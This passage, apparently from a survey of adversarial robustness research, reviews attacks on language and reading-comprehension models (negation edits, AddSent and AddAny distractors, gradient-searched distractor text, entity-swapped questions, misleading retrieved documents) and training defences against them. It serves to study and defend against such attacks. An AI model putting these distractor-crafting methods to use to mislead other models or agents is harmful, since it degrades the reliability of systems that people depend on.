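Without adversarial training, the version of VHRED that splits words scored 5.86 and 3.54 on input with grammar errors, not significantly below its 5.99 and 3.66 on normal input. The original VHRED had similar scores (5.93 and 3.67) after training on grammar errors. Splitting words also reduced the vocabulary by about 15,000 entries, which made training faster. The reported test covers only grammar errors, and there is no obvious reason why splitting words would help with negation.

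### Edited messages and current models

Subword vocabularies have since become standard, and current models cope fairly well with surface errors. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models that use software tools to carry out requests, including OpenAI's o4-mini. Most of the models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Typos and paraphrases in the user's request or the tool descriptions lowered every model's accuracy by less than five percentage points. The test used only 199 original requests, so each figure has an uncertainty of about seven points and the test could have missed modest effects. Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which rephrased requests and modified toolkits reduced performance by 13–19%.

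Edits that can change the meaning are harder for models to handle. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) asked models whether the last message of a conversation contradicts earlier ones. They edited the conversations in 17 ways, with around 100 examples of each, and had people label the edited versions without seeing the original labels. Negation changed the right answer in 41% of cases. All eight models, including GPT-5, had serious trouble with negation, and most also did poorly when an edit swapped two people's roles, such as changing "Bob sued Bill" to "Bill sued Bob". Across tasks, fluent edits like these caused more trouble than misspellings. Telling GPT-5 in advance what kind of edit to expect did not consistently improve its results.

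The score in *FLUKE* counts every switch between a right and a wrong answer, so it combines over-sensitivity with over-stability. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *PragWorld*. They made small changes to conversations between two people, such as turning "he didn't" into "he did", and asked yes-or-no questions about the edited versions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 72.7% of questions correctly when the edit changed the answer and 66.7% when it didn't. But it got the original and every edited version right for only 37.8% of conversations.

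An edited conversation still has a definite answer to a yes-or-no question, so ordinary training with correct labels works both for edits that change the answer and for edits that don't. Vashistha and colleagues trained models on about 2,100 automatically edited conversations and tested them on 500 edited by hand. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose to 82.0% on edits that changed the answer and 76.9% on edits that didn't, and the share of conversations where it got every version right rose to 55.1%.

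Closer reading explains only part of the improvement. Before training, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B was right on 98.7% of questions whose answer was "no" and 17.0% of those whose answer was "yes". Afterwards the figures were 87.4% and 63.9%, so part of its large gain presumably came from no longer saying "no" to nearly everything. The training and test conversations also came from the same two datasets and shared many types of edit.

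Zhou and colleagues also tried training, using reinforcement learning on altered requests, tool descriptions and lists of tools. Typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by only 2.0 points before training and 0.9 after, a difference well within the margin of error. Training helped more with tool failures, such as timeouts, even though it had not included any. The accuracy lost to these failures fell from 31.5 to 23.1 points, apparently because the model became more likely to retry a failed call. The benefit did transfer to a different kind of problem, but the result comes from one model with 3 billion parameters, and none of the edits changed what the user wanted.

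### Training a current model to respond to negation

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to Add Negation. The researchers inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight models repeated their old answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. These are single questions, not conversations, and they are odd enough that a person might well suspect a typing mistake, but "Madrid" is still a wrong answer to the question as written.

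The model repeated its original answer more often when it had been more confident in it. Negation still affects the models internally, even when they repeat the answer. In Gemma 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues found components that suppress the original answer after a negation. When the model failed, these components were active but too weak. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly found internal effects of negation that did not reach the models' output.

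Yoon and colleagues therefore designed a training method, ALiT, that demands a larger correction when the original answer was more confident. It works with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let $z(x)$ be the logits for the original question and $z(x')$ those for the negated one. The method exaggerates the change that the model already makes:

$$\tilde{z} = z(x) + \beta\,[z(x') - z(x)], \qquad \beta \geq 1$$

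It chooses the smallest $\beta$ at which some other answer beats the old one by $\alpha m$, where $m$ is the old answer's original lead and $\alpha$ is a constant. Suppose Madrid has a logit of 10 and Paris 6 on the original question, and they have 8 and 7 on the negated one. Madrid's original lead is 4. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, Paris needs a lead of 2, so $\beta$ is 2 and the target logits are 6 for Madrid and 8 for Paris. Training then pushes the model towards these targets on negated questions and penalizes changes to its output on ordinary ones. Niu and Bansal's loss uses a margin of 0.1 regardless of the model's confidence.

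Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from one dataset and tested it on five others. They compared ALiT with three standard methods: supervised fine-tuning on substitute answers, unlikelihood training (which makes the old answer less probable), and direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers). The second column gives the share of changed answers that were of the right type, such as a city when the question asks for a city. The third column is 100 minus the percentage of answers that were the most frequent answer, averaged over question types.

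| Training | Answer changed | Right type of answer | Variety of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1 |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1 |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5 |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7 |

DPO scores nearly perfectly in the first column, the criterion Niu and Bansal used for Should-Change edits, but almost half of its new answers were the wrong type of answer. Unlikelihood training did only slightly better. Both results support the concern about a loss that discourages the old reply without indicating a suitable new one.

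Supervised fine-tuning avoided this problem but relied on a few stock answers, which fail when the question rules them out. When a model's most common answer to negated questions was also the original answer, fine-tuning reduced how often the model changed its answer, from 34.2% to 18.8% of cases. ALiT raised the rate to only 40.2%, so even with the best of these methods, the model still repeated the original answer in most such cases.

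## Does training on distractor sentences make reading models robust?

Reading comprehension avoids the main difficulty of the dialogue experiments because we still know the right answer after adding a distractor sentence. But the first model trained on distractors seems to have learned mostly where to expect them.

### How AddSent writes a distractor

Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, turns the question into a misleading statement. One of their examples starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

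1. AddSent changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words, and replaces names and numbers with the word that has the nearest embedding. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", so the question is now "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the right one. There are 26 types, each with one fixed fake answer. The right answer here is a proper noun that the software doesn't recognize as a named entity, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
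3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence's grammar, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

AddSent then tries every approved sentence at the end of the passage and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. AddOneSent adds a randomly chosen approved sentence instead, so it needs no access to the model.

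AddAny does not try to produce grammatical text. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them repeatedly. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that most lowers the expected F1, calculated from the model's probabilities. The result is gibberish full of words from the question. The search can take thousands of queries per passage and needs the model's probabilities as well as its answers.

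### The results in 2017

On 1,000 SQuAD questions, AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. A high score on ordinary questions gave little protection, as the model with the highest fell from 81.1 to 39.4. The most robust model scored 46.6 under attack. Jia and Liang ran AddAny on only four models, whose average F1 fell from 75.7 to 6.7.

People did much better. Their F1 was 92.6 on the original passages, 89.2 on AddOneSent and 79.5 under AddSent. The AddSent score is lower partly because it counts the worst result from up to five versions of a passage, so a careless mistake on any of them lowers it, whereas AddOneSent has only one version. When people went wrong under AddSent, they took their answer from the distractor in only 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the models.

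The models tended to still answer correctly under attack when the passage repeated the question's wording. Among the questions that one model still got right, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The models also did better on short questions, because changing one word of a short question leaves the distractor with less in common with it. Both patterns suggest that the models selected the sentence that best matched the question. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) attribute this to SQuAD. In most of its passages, the sentence with the answer has a similar structure to the question, so training rarely penalizes a model for relying on this similarity.

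The sixteen models were built only for this task, so their scores are now of historical interest. The training experiments that followed are still useful because they show how a model can pass a robustness test for the wrong reason.

### What BiDAF learned from AddSent

Running all of AddSent on the whole training set would have cost too much, so Jia and Liang ran only the first three steps, which don't need crowdworkers. They then trained BiDAF, one of the sixteen models, from scratch on the original and altered passages together.

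| Test | F1, original training data | F1, with distractors added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The model lost almost all of the improvement shown in the second row when it was tested on AddSentMod. AddSentMod uses the same rules as AddSent but puts the distractor at the start of the passage and changes the list of fake answers, so that "Charles Babbage" replaces "Jeff Dean" as the fake person. Neither change should matter to a model that understands the passage. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject AddSent's usual fake answers.

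AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and its fake answers, so its results can't show which shortcut mattered more. Wang and Bansal separated the two changes in experiments with a stronger version of BiDAF. After training on AddSent's distractors, this model scored 79.55 F1 with the distractor at the end and 51.96 with it at the start. Changing the fake answers as well lowered the score to 46.85. Position therefore accounts for about 28 of the 33 points lost.

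### AddSentDiverse

Wang and Bansal's remedy, AddSentDiverse, removes both clues from the training data. It inserts each distractor at a random position and draws the fake answer at random from SQuAD answers of the same type. Altered passages made up 20% of the training data in these experiments. The table gives F1 scores.

| Training data | Ordinary questions | AddSent | Distractor first | Distractor at random position | AddSentMod |
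|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The model trained on AddSentDiverse does slightly worse on AddSent than the one trained on AddSent itself, presumably because it can't use the shortcuts. It does 30 points better on AddSentMod.

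Wang and Bansal also varied only the position of the distractors in the training data.

| Position in training | F1, distractor last | F1, distractor first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

They explain these results by supposing that the model learns how far distractors usually are from each end of the passage. To test this, they made two more training sets, one with the distractor always as the third sentence and one with it always as the sixth. SQuAD passages are short, so a sixth sentence is often at or near the end. They predicted that the model trained on sixth-sentence distractors would score much higher when the distractor came last than when it came first, and it did (77.73 compared with 64.42). They predicted a smaller gap in the same direction for the model trained on third-sentence distractors,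 which scored 75.47 with the distractor last and 72.79 with it first.

Varying the fake answers made less difference. Of two models trained with distractors in random positions, the one trained on a fixed list of fake answers lost 3.7 points when the list changed, while the one trained on varied answers lost 0.4.

The last part of the remedy addresses antonyms, which a model can easily confuse. Word embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, and antonyms such as "domestic" and "foreign" appear in similar ones. Wang and Bansal therefore gave the model two extra inputs for each word, taken from WordNet. For a word in the question, these indicate whether the passage contains a synonym or an antonym of it, and vice versa for a word in the passage. With AddSentDiverse training, the extra inputs raised F1 from 76.95 to 78.91 on AddSent and from 83.49 to 84.49 on ordinary questions.

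Wang and Bansal say that these inputs make a model more robust only in combination with adversarial training, since ordinary SQuAD has too few examples to teach the model to use them. Their AddSent results don't support this, because the inputs raised the score by 2.15 points without adversarial training and 1.96 with it. The improvement on ordinary questions did depend on adversarial training. The inputs are also unusually well suited to AddSent, which takes its antonyms from WordNet too.

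Distraction doesn't explain most of the final model's remaining errors on AddSent, since in 63.7% of them the model had also failed on the question without the distractor. In 33.3% of the errors, it chose words from the distractor, mostly because AddSent had replaced a name, a change the WordNet inputs don't address, or because the distractor was faulty and answered the question.

All four adversarial tests are variants of one generator, so these results don't show that the problem is nearly solved. The tests alter the question in the same way and build the distractor sentence with the same rules, which makes them level 2 at most in the earlier table of unseen attacks. A model might still learn to recognize sentences built by those rules, or to notice that a name drawn from another article doesn't fit the passage. Wang and Bansal hoped their method would work against other kinds of inserted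 text but didn't test any.

### Distractors generated from the model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, did test other kinds. They argued that hand-written rules cover only the attacks somebody has thought of, so they replaced the rules with a search for whatever misleads the current model.

The search inserts ten empty slots between two sentences of a passage. The embedding in slot $i$ is a weighted mixture of word embeddings $v_j$:

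$$e'_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1 in each slot. The vocabulary is limited to 200 words, mostly related to the question and the passage. The model stays fixed while gradient steps adjust the weights to minimize

$$L = L_a + 0.5\,L_c + R_s$$

$L_a$ is small when the model picks its answer from the inserted text, and $L_c$ is small when the model gives the right answer a low probability. $R_s$ pushes the inserted text towards or away from the wording of the question and the answer sentence. Liu and colleagues choose the direction at random to vary the distractors.

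Finally, the method fills each slot with the word that has the largest weight, so a mixture of 70% "theory" and 30% "absent" becomes "theory". The distractor therefore consists of real words, although the search uses vectors. Liu and colleagues generate distractors for 5% of the training data, retrain the model on the enlarged set and repeat the process up to five times. For a question about a theory of combustion, one distractor reads "something on not absent theory absent nor idea lighter quality", and the model ERNIE 2.0 answered "lighter quality".

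They tested the retrained models on five sets of altered passages. AddSent and AddAny come from Jia and Liang, and "Extended AddAny" draws on a larger vocabulary. "Answer removed" repeats the sentence that contains the answer, but without the answer. "Negated answer" adds a statement that a fake answer is not the answer. The table shows F1 for two of the four models.

| Model and added training data | AddSent | AddAny | Extended AddAny | Answer removed | Negated answer |
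|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, none | 49.9 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 74.4 | 69.9 |
| BERT-base, AddSentDiverse | 80.4 | 84.9 | 61.2 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| BERT-base, generated | 57.2 | 83.5 | 70.7 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| BERT-base, both | 81.7 | 85.2 | 70.0 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| ERNIE 2.0, none | 64.8 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| ERNIE 2.0, AddSentDiverse | 89.1 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| ERNIE 2.0, generated | 70.8 | 92.0 | 79.6 | 88.2 | 89.1 |
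| ERNIE 2.0, both | 89.6 | 91.2 | 79.4 | 88.5 | 88.2 |

Training on generated distractors, which are meaningless strings of words, helps most against other distractors of the same kind. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7 points on the last three sets, compared with 1.7 for AddSentDiverse, and conclude that their method is more general. But nearly four-fifths of that gain comes from Extended AddAny. On the other two sets, the average gain across the four models is about 1.5 points, and QANet, the oldest model, got slightly worse on both. These two sets are also weak attacks, which leaves little room for improvement.

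Training on generated distractors helped much less against AddSent's fluent sentences than training on AddSentDiverse did, so knowing the attack in advance was still a considerable advantage. Adding generated distractors to AddSentDiverse raised ERNIE 2.0's average over the five sets only from 86.0 to 87.4.

Training on AddSentDiverse also worked surprisingly well against AddAny, whose distractors are not sentences. It raised BERT-base by 37 points but did not help QANet. But the AddAny scores probably overstate how robust all the models are. When Jia and Liang searched for distractors against a particular model, its F1 fell to between 2.7 and 11.7, but other models scored 25 to 61 on the same passages. BERT-base and ERNIE 2.0 scored 47.8 and 68.2 before retraining, which suggests that the test reused passages built to fool older models. A new search against the retrained models would be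 a harder test.

### Distracting passages and recent language models

Distractors now occur without an attacker in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the language model's prompt. Some of those matches don't answer the question.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how distracting such a passage is by showing a model only that passage. They tell the model to decline if the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the score is the probability that it answers anyway. They count a passage as hard if it scores above 0.8 and weak if it scores below 0.2. When they placed a hard passage next to one with the right answer, the accuracy of seven models fell by 6 to 11 points. The accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with a hard passage, but by only one point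 with a weak one.

One of their questions asks which film features the song "On the Road Again". The answer in the relevant passage is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A generated distractor mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* but describes its connection to the song as a misconception. The small model Falcon-3-3B still gave that film as its answer. As with AddSent, the added text doesn't contradict the right answer and misleads only a careless reader.

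Better search makes this problem worse. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages a search system ranked highest were also the most distracting to the language model, and that a second ranking step increased the effect.

Larger models also do worse when given distracting text. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4's F1 score fell by 14 points when four misleading paragraphs accompanied questions that require several facts. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that one irrelevant passage lowered the accuracy of 38 models on a graduate economics exam by about 11 points.

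*MisleadQA* (2026) resembles AddSent. It gives models a true passage that doesn't apply to the question, using only questions that the model answers correctly on its own. On average, six models chose the wrong answer suggested by the passage in 29.3% of cases. OLMo-2-13B, an older model, did so in 72.8%, while the other five averaged 20.6%. OLMo-2-13B chose the suggested answer 62.3% of the time even when it classified the passage as not applicable in a separate test. Unlike in AddSent, the prompt contained no passage with the right answer, so the models had to rely on memory.

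Distractors that resemble the question can still lower a model's score far more than random text does. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on eleven tasks with different kinds of added text. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 without added text, 85.0 with a random document and 37.4 with a distractor written for the question. On competition mathematics, the same kind of distractor lowered its score by less than five points.

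Some of the fall on MuSiQue may not be distraction in AddSent's sense. Lee and colleagues describe filtering out distractors that help with the question, but this might not remove distractors that contradict the right answer. Their overall averages are harmonic means, which one very low score can pull down sharply. One small model's average fell by 80.6%, largely because it scored 0.8 on a single tool-use task.

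Contradictory evidence is a separate problem from AddSent distractors, which are harmless when read correctly. The model has to decide which source to trust, and the losses can be much greater. In *DRNOISE* (2026), one misleading document lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, acting as a research agent, from 81.7% to 15.7%, even though the agent had also found the true information in every task. In *MisleadQA*, false passages that applied to the question misled models in 75.4% of cases.

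### Meaningless text

Meaningless text hardly affects the average accuracy of strong models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before benchmark questions, and GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks.

Accuracy on individual questions changed more than the average did. Zhang and colleagues asked each question repeatedly and compared how often the model was right with and without the added text. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 26.2 points, after a correction for random variation. Gains on other questions offset much of this loss in the average. For GPT-5.5, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 10.0 points.

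On that benchmark, meaningless text affected different questions for each model, and the average correlation between models was zero. Amiraz and colleagues found that a distracting passage that misled one model tended to mislead others too, so plausible distractors seem to exploit a weakness that many models share.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (*The Intrusion Pathway*, 2026) investigated why irrelevant sentences distract models by looking inside five open models with at most about 8 billion parameters. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the raw score of "Berlin", even though the added sentence suggests no other city. They traced part of the effect to a few attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. When the irrelevant sentence is present, these heads attend less to the question and contribute less to the right answer.

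### Training recent models against distraction

Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages in random order. One training set used the top search results as passages. Another used the most distracting passages available, and half of its questions had no relevant passage. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B with no fine-tuning, after training on top results and after training on hard distractors, in that order.

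| Question set | Answer in the passages | Answer not in the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (used in training) | 56.7, 63.2, 59.8 | 12.8, 19.9, 32.0 |
| PopQA | 61.3, 75.1, 71.2 | 8.7, 18.0, 21.6 |
| TriviaQA | 86.4, 87.5, 87.0 | 39.8, 58.4, 68.9 |
| WebQA | 53.8, 59.6, 59.7 | 19.0, 30.4, 36.8 |

Training on hard distractors helped most when the passages didn't contain the answer. The model then has to ignore the passages and answer from memory, as it was trained to do in half of the examples. When the answer was present, as it always is in AddSent, training on top search results worked as well or better. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B, however, benefited with or without the answer present on the three question sets it hadn't trained on. The questions in those sets were new, but the distractors came from the same methods as the training distractors, so the experiment doesn't test a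 kind of attack the model hadn't seen in training.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that training with harder distractors also produced the most robust models in mathematical reasoning, including on problems unlike those in training. *OpenDecoder* (2026) describes training on search results after replacing half of the passages with less relevant ones and optionally shuffling the order. Like Wang and Bansal's random placement, shuffling keeps the model from identifying irrelevant passages by their position.

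Fine-tuning can also make models worse. Lee and colleagues trained three models on questions with distractors and compared ordinary fine-tuning with two versions of reinforcement learning. One version rewarded only correct answers, and the other also rewarded the model for quoting or paraphrasing the useful part of the prompt while it reasoned. The scores below are averages over the eleven tasks, with distractors written for each question.

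| Model | No training | Fine-tuning | Reward for the answer | Reward for answer and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |

Lee and colleagues blame the failure of fine-tuning on forgetting, the loss of abilities the models already had. That would help explain why Amiraz and colleagues had better results, since they trained and tested on the same kind of short factual question, while Lee and colleagues also tested mathematics and tool use.

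Reinforcement learning recovered only part of the performance lost to distractors. On MuSiQue, the DeepSeek model scored 60.0 without distractors and 8.1 with them. Rewarding correct answers raised the score with distractors to 34.3. Adding the reward for finding the source gave 30.3, so the extra reward didn't help on this task. The same procedure produced the training and test distractors, although the underlying questions were different.

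Instead of training the models, Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten attention heads in each one, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the irrelevant text. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks and kept most of the benefit of helpful text. They had chosen the heads using simple factual questions, so the method carried over to other tasks, but it requires knowing which part of the prompt is irrelevant.

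## Can a reading model learn to notice that the question has changed?

A distractor changes the passage but not the right answer. Welbl and colleagues instead kept the passage and changed the question so that the passage no longer answered it. A good model should then stop giving the old answer. Training on such questions made models much better at this, but helped less against other kinds of attack.

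### Searching for a question that keeps the old answer

The test needs a model that can decline to answer. SQuAD 2.0 extends SQuAD with over 43,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable even though the passage doesn't answer them. A model trained on it can output "no answer" instead of a span.

One passage describes a Spanish attack on Fort Caroline, after which the Spanish renamed the fort San Mateo. Asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", BERT Large answers "San Mateo" with a probability of 0.98. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaces "Fort Caroline" in the question, the passage no longer answers it, but the model still answers "San Mateo", now with a probability of 0.99.

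The attack changes the question in two ways. An entity swap replaces a name with another of the same type, such as "Italy" with "Las Vegas". A word swap replaces a word with another of the same part of speech, so that "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" becomes "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" The replacements come from the Wikipedia passages in the training set, which supply an average of 5,126 names per type and 2,337 words per part of speech.

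An altered question $x'$ counts as a successful attack if the model's original answer $\hat{y}$ becomes more probable than it was for the original question $x$:

$$\Delta = P(\hat{y} \mid x') - P(\hat{y} \mid x) > 0$$

This is stricter than the definition of over-stability, which only requires the answer to stay the same. But it is also looser, because the original answer doesn't have to be right. The model's original answer exactly matched a reference answer on only 56.4% of the questions that Welbl and colleagues could attack.

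There are too many combinations of replacements to try them all, so the attack uses beam search, which follows only the most promising ones. It first tries a limited number of random replacements in the original question and keeps the five altered questions with the largest $\Delta$. If none succeeds, it makes another replacement in each of the five and again keeps the best five. The search stops at the first success. The radius $\rho$ is the maximum number of rounds, and the candidate budget $\eta$ limits how many replacements the attack tries on each question in a round. With a radius of 6 and a budget of 256, the attack needs at most 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 runs of the model per original question.

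Welbl and colleagues report the share of questions for which the search found at least one successful attack, excluding questions the model had declined to answer. Word swaps succeeded on over 60% of questions with a radius of 1 and a budget of 32, and on 95% with larger searches. Entity swaps succeeded on 34% with the smallest search and 54.7% with a radius of 6 and a budget of 256.

A model trained on the original SQuAD was more vulnerable, at 70% for the smallest search with entity swaps. It had no way to decline to answer, so it is unclear what it should have done instead. Still, the difference suggests that training on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions makes a model depend more on the names in the question.

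RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, was vulnerable on 34.5% of questions, compared with 54.7% for BERT under the same search. BERT was vulnerable on 90.7% of the questions where RoBERTa was, but the specific altered questions that worked on RoBERTa also worked on BERT in only 17.5% of cases.

### How many successful attacks are valid?

A random replacement can produce nonsense or leave the right answer unchanged. Welbl and colleagues therefore inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind.

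| Result of the check | Word swaps | Entity swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid attack | 51% | 84% |
| Syntax error | 10% | 6% |
| Incoherent question | 24% | 5% |
| Original answer still right | 15% | 5% |

Asking when Tuvalu, rather than the United States, withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord is a valid attack. "Who built the monks?" isn't valid because it is incoherent, and replacing "annual" with "every year" in a question about fees isn't valid because the answer stays the same.

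If these proportions hold for all the successful attacks, word swaps produced a valid attack on about 48% of questions (51% of 95%) and entity swaps on about 46% (84% of 54.7%). The much higher success rate of word swaps therefore seems to come mostly from bad questions. These estimates are rough, and they are probably low because the search stops at its first success and might have found a valid attack later.

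The standard for "valid" was also loose enough to include "What is Jacksonville's hottest recorded atm?", where "atm" had replaced "temperature". The passage doesn't answer that question, but a person might reasonably assume a typo and give the temperature. Welbl and colleagues used only the cleaner entity swaps in the rest of their experiments.

### Training on altered questions

Niu and Bansal had no correct reply to offer after a Should-Change edit, so their loss could only discourage the old one. Here the altered question has a definite label, "no answer", and the ordinary likelihood loss works:

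$$L = L(\Omega) + \lambda L(\Omega')$$

$\Omega$ is the original training data and $\Omega'$ the altered questions. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.25 on SQuAD 2.0.

Welbl and colleagues compared two ways of choosing $\Omega'$. The first, which they call data augmentation, swaps entities at random. The second, adversarial training, runs a small search (radius 1, budget 32) against the current model and uses only the swaps that succeed. They trained BERT Large on SQuAD 2.0 and the smaller BERT Base on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. In the table, the three attack success columns show the percentage of questions with at least one successful attack. "New names" means the attack used only names absent from the training attack.

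| Data and training | Attack, budget 32 | Attack, budget 256 | New names, budget 256 | F1, answerable questions | Accuracy, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, ordinary | 44.0 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0, random swaps | 4.5 | 18.9 | 20.7 | 72.2 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0, searched swaps | 11.0 | 28.3 | 23.8 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
| NewsQA, ordinary | 34.2 | 37.3 | 36.2 | 53.1 | 61.6 |
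| NewsQA, random swaps | 7.1 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 53.6 | 62.1 |
| NewsQA, searched swaps | 20.1 | 29.1 | 28.5 | 50.4 | 67.1 |

Both methods made the models much less vulnerable, and almost all of the benefit carried over to new names. But a test with new names is only level 2 in the earlier table of unseen attacks, because the procedure is the same. The models were still far from immune. Raising the budget from 32 to 256 increased the success rate against the SQuAD model trained on random swaps from 4.5% to 18.9%.

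Overall F1 on SQuAD 2.0 hardly changed, at 76.5 with ordinary training, 76.5 with random swaps and 76.7 with searched swaps. But random swaps lowered F1 on answerable questions by 4.9 points and raised accuracy on unanswerable ones by 4.7, so part of the protection may come from the model declining to answer more often. That can't be the whole explanation, because on NewsQA random swaps nearly halved the attack success rate while F1 on answerable questions rose slightly.

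Surprisingly, random swaps worked better than swaps chosen to fool the model. Welbl and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the attack. The set-up may also have contributed. When the search found no successful swap, the method used another ordinary example, so the model probably saw fewer altered questions than with random swaps. The search also favors swaps that leave the old answer correct, because a good model keeps its answer after such swaps. Labeling these questions "no answer" trains the model to reject correct answers.

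### Distractors and biased training data

Welbl and colleagues also used distractors to test the BERT Large model trained on random swaps. Its F1 rose from 66.0 to 70.3 on AddSent and from 74.9 to 76.5 on AddOneSent, though the share of exactly correct answers on AddOneSent barely changed (70.1% to 70.2%). Any gain is notable because distractors belong to a different family of attacks (level 4), but the AddSent gain is small compared with the 30 points BERT Base gained on that test when Liu and colleagues trained it on distractors.

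In their other test, which had no attacker, they trained BERT Base on passages that contained only one possible answer of the right type. If a question begins "How many" and the passage contains a single number, for instance, the model can learn to pick the number without reading the rest of the question. The test passages contained several numbers, dates or people, so this shortcut no longer worked. The last column of the table gives the F1 of a control model whose training and test data came from the same mixture.

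| Type of answer | F1, biased data | F1, biased data and random swaps | F1, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

The altered questions help because they make the shortcut give wrong answers. The passage still contains a single number, but the right output is now "no answer", so the model has to use the rest of the question. The largest gain, 10.9 points for numbers, closes about a third of the gap to the control. In a second experiment with a different data split, the gain for numbers was similar (10.0 points), but the gains for dates and people were only 2.4 and 0.3 points.

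### Do human-written unanswerable questions help against distractors?

SQuAD 2.0 contains unanswerable questions that closely resemble the passage, so training on it may make a model robust without any special attack. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* by training BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on either SQuAD 1.1 (the original version) or SQuAD 2.0. They then added automatically generated distractors in the style of AddOneSent to the passages of answerable questions. The table shows F1 before and after the attack.

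| Model | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0, free to decline | SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 → 63.8 | 78.4 → 55.2 | 88.5 → 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 → 70.5 | 84.8 → 58.0 | 91.4 → 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 → 68.6 | 85.8 → 58.9 | 91.3 → 75.8 |

Training on unanswerable questions changed the kind of errors the models made, although at first it appeared to make them worse. After the attack, the models trained on SQuAD 1.1 switched from a right to a wrong answer on 24.5% to 28.7% of questions. Those trained on SQuAD 2.0 did so on only 8.0% to 10.9%, but switched to "no answer" on another 14.7% to 20.5%. When they declined to answer, the right answer was often their second choice. With the option to decline removed by Tran and colleagues, these models beat their SQuAD 1.1 counterparts under attack by 4.6 to 7.2 points.

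The forced models mostly kept their advantage on five other datasets, where their average F1 under attack was 42.3, compared with 39.3 for models trained on SQuAD 1.1. The exception was HotpotQA, where the average fell from 46.1 to 43.2 because SpanBERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 did much worse even without an attack.

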